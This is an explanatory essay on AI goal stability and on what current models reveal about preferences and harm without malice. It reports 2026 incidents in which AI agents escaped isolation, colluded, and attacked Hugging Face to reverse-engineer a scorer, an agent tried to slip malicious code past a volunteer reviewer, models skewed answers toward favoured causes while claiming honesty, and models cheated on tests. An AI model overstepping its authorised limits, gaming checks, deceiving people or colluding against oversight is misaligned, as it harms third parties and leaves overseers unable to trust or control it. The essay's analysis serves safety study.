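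Suppose a machine's goal is to cure diseases, and it could rewrite itself to be satisfied with doing nothing. The change would be a complete success by the new goal but a disaster by the present one, because nobody would get cured. The machine will refuse to make the change if it judges by its present goal and foresees the result, but it might accept if it judges by the new goal or doesn't think ahead.

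Real machines will foresee some consequences and miss others. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines agents with incomplete knowledge and an imperfect ability to pursue their goals. Such an agent could change its goal slightly by mistake each time it built a new version of itself. If the mistakes were random, many would cancel out, and after 10,000 versions the goal would typically move about 100 times as far as in a single step. The goal would move 10,000 times as far if something kept pushing it in the same direction, such as competition that rewarded spending less on people.

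A machine could also discover that its goal made no sense. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a machine told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If it concludes that there are no souls, it has nothing to maximise and no instructions for what to do instead. A goal like making human life meaningful might turn out to be just as unclear. We couldn't predict the machine's new goal from the old one, though it wouldn't necessarily turn against us.

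Machines might also pick up changes in goals from each other. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent AI agents, told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often drifted too. A superintelligence might avoid this, but it could also drift if its predecessors' work shaped what it learned.

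People could try to catch such changes early. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index", which compares a system's output before and after it improves itself, and reports success on three kinds of test task. Measuring whether a superintelligence still cared about people would be much harder, especially if it had something to hide. Other options are to have several machines watch each other or to make part of the machine unchangeable, but *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) considers both naive. It recommends giving the machine a further goal of managing changes to its goals sensibly, but that goal could drift too.

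For peace to last, any promise a machine made to us would have to bind the machines that replaced it. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, and later governments broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. A successor will keep an old promise if it wants to or if breaking it would harm it too much. A machine that could choose its successor's goals might do better than any government has, because it could make its successor want to keep the promise. People could also insist that the older machine stay in charge until they had tested the new one, which would be easier if new versions came every few years instead of every few hours.

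But a machine that reliably passed on its goals would also pass on any mistakes in them. If it had slightly misunderstood what people wanted, the safeguards that kept its concern for us from fading would also make the misunderstanding harder to correct.

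## What present AI systems show about goals and harm without malice

A machine can pass on only the goals it has, and the goals of the first machines will depend on how people train them. Researchers have no superintelligence to examine, but they can study today's language models to see what goals training produces and whether the models harm people as a by-product of their work. As before, saying that a model has goals or preferences doesn't imply that it feels anything.

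### Do models prefer anything?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models answer questions about their preferences more or less at random. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose between pairs of them. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

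A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. If it chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ² measures how much that value varies between occasions, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the outcome it values more about 76% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

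Some of the rankings were unpleasant. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But these exchange rates depend on the assumption that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If the number of lives barely affects a model's choices, even a slight preference for one nationality will look like an enormous difference in how much the model values each life.

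Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences, especially the strongest, were reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that an intelligent agent will protect its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist change. The researchers also retrained a model's political preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

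### Do the preferences affect what models do?

This method can detect a consistent ranking, but it can't show whether a model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that each model's ranking predicted its further choices, with an average accuracy of 94%. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. In the main test, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing what the researchers had promised.

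| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when the researchers urged them to, but offering them an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking isn't evidence of motivation. That seems right, though the test may have been too weak to reveal some motives. Many of the outcomes differed only in whose lives would be saved, and a person who prefers one charity can still write an equally good letter for another. The models did write worse when their success would help a harmful cause.

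Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave the choices more direct consequences by making 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. Models chose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, more often than shorter versions of creative ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Two of the researchers, Salib and Goldstein, who proposed property rights for AI systems, hope that knowing what AIs prefer could help people trade with them.

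The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question doesn't have to flatter anyone.

They also report that models seek "leisure", but the evidence for this is weaker. They let models write whatever they liked, then wrote questions that would lead to similar text, and found that models preferred these questions to almost all others. This preference may only reflect the models' existing tendency to produce that kind of text. More generally, the experiment measures which tasks models choose, so it can't show what models want to happen in the world.

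*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the models' stated preferences do.

### Answers that favour a good cause

A model's values can also affect its answers to questions that have nothing to do with values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers then reversed the rule and compared the estimates.

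Most models leaned towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, the cause needed an estimate below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and ended at 36 million. Along the way, it described 48 million in its summarised reasoning as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Alibaba's Qwen models were more open about aiming for the good cause.

When the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI, Claude models also gave a lower chance that the AI boom would collapse. GPT models did not similarly favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In a smaller experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This suggests that preferences sometimes affect effort, despite what Zhou and Ackerman found in writing tasks.

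The method detects bias only by comparing many answers to slightly different questions, so a user who sees one answer couldn't detect it. A model that shows no bias may be impartial, or it may have no preference about which cause gets the money. Betley and colleagues add that many of the biases were small, and that they developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors.

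These results count against the idea that training produces machines with no concern for anything human. The models favoured charity and disliked boring work, perhaps because they learned from human writing. But several also misled people while claiming to be honest. A machine could therefore care about good causes and still be hard to trust, especially if people had to rely on it for information they couldn't check.

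### When one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Betley and some of the same colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned more than how to write insecure code. One explanation is that it learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user.

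Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues, reports the same effect after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than by copying examples. The researchers found what they call a "bad boy" persona in the models' chains of thought. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment is broad, but that some questions produce much worse answers than others. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity before the harmful training, so the effects of that training seem to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

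These experiments show that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training. They can't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. They also mostly test a model's answers, and a model that says something monstrous might not act on it. If bad habits spread because models learn whole characters from human writing, good habits might spread too, but developers would need to know which character they were training the model to adopt.

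### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

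Roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't checking their records in this way, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting answers they already had.

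The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining access to shared systems more generally. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. Another AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

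The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One observed that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and another overrode its own objection with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be manipulative, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. But such concerns rarely made much difference. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried.

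Many agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is evidence against the idea that any capable agent will try to survive at all costs, but it fits Bostrom's view that software with many copies would put its goal ahead of any one copy's survival. It also suggests that relying on machines to restrain each other is risky, since these agents cooperated at an outsider's expense. However, OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, so they may not have developed this loyalty by themselves.

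The investigation had serious limits. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule out that it had. They also couldn't question the other model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last we get.

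### Deception that nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

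In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

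AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. But agents in other runs broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

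It is hard to estimate a rate of misbehavior from either incident. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, but most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Only a small share of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but most of the others never found the message board. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. The low overall share reflects how few agents had the opportunity more than how many would have declined it.

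### How closely this resembles the anthill

In both incidents, machines harmed or tried to harm people without any sign of hatred. Hugging Face was in their way, or they thought it was, like the anthill in the way of Hawking's hydroelectric project. The agents also sought access and computing resources because these might help with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts.

But the agents weren't completely indifferent. Some recognised that what they were doing was wrong, and a few gave up a plan for that reason. Christiano suggests that a trace of kindness might be enough to save us. It may be enough when sparing people requires almost no sacrifice, but these agents' concern usually didn't stop them when stopping meant giving up a passing score.

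The incidents also differ from Hawking's example because people, unlike the ants, could investigate the machines and stop them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including chains of thought in which many agents openly discussed their reasons. Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents by 13 July, two days after the main attack began, and AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of noticing a problem. But both responses came after the agents had started to act, and a machine whose reasoning people couldn't read would be harder to investigate.

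### Can developers fix such failures?

The best evidence that AI systems can help correct bad behaviour in other models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They had Claude look for ways to retrain models that showed ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude read published research, proposed a method, tried it and used the results to improve its next attempt.

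The researchers measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, if a model scored 60 out of 100 before retraining and 94 afterwards, the method closed 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. Across the ten failures, Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap, while the proposals of six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, because they couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

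In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This gives reason to hope that weaker machines could help keep stronger ones safe, though the difference between these two models is tiny compared with the difference between humans and ants.

Claude could fix only failures that people had already learned to measure. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks, and the tests are an imperfect guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. Claude tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research records, or 2.4%. Another Claude model checked the records, so the true number may be higher. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they, too, were trying to cheat to get a better score.

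In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. Anthropic knows more about the model than outsiders do, but it also built the model and earns money from it, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence. Companies that use their own models to help with such judgements also risk bias, because a model may favour others from the same company. When Betley and colleagues asked Claude to grade answers, it gave higher marks to those labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, even though the same model had written them all. Asking for fair grades removed this bias in Claude, but not in OpenAI's coding agent.

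Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. It is reassuring that OpenAI noticed the problem and gave up the release because of it. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent accidents inside the company.

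### From these systems to a superintelligence

Present systems could make a superintelligence look more dangerous than it would be. The worst behaviour occurred in security tests, where agents were trying to break into things and some had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. A more capable machine might solve more of its tasks legitimately, or understand that its makers would rather hear that a task was impossible. It would probably also make fewer mistakes like attacking a company to get past an imaginary check. Developers learn from each incident and may have much better ways to train a superintelligence by the time anyone can build one.

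Present systems could also make a superintelligence look safer than it would be. The agents in these incidents left plenty of evidence, and their attacks failed or did limited damage partly because they weren't capable enough. A superintelligence equally willing to break rules could do far more harm before anyone noticed. It might also hide its goals until people could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe. Even Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models dislike coercive power relies on the models' own answers, and a machine that wanted power might give the same ones.

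More testing would help with ordinary failures but can't rule out rare ones. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below

3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and a model that performed a billion tasks could fail 300,000 times. Most of those failures might be harmless, but a machine able to take over would need to succeed only once. This estimate also assumes that the machine behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A superintelligence might be able to tell when it is being tested, and after gaining power it might also face choices that no test could have offered it.
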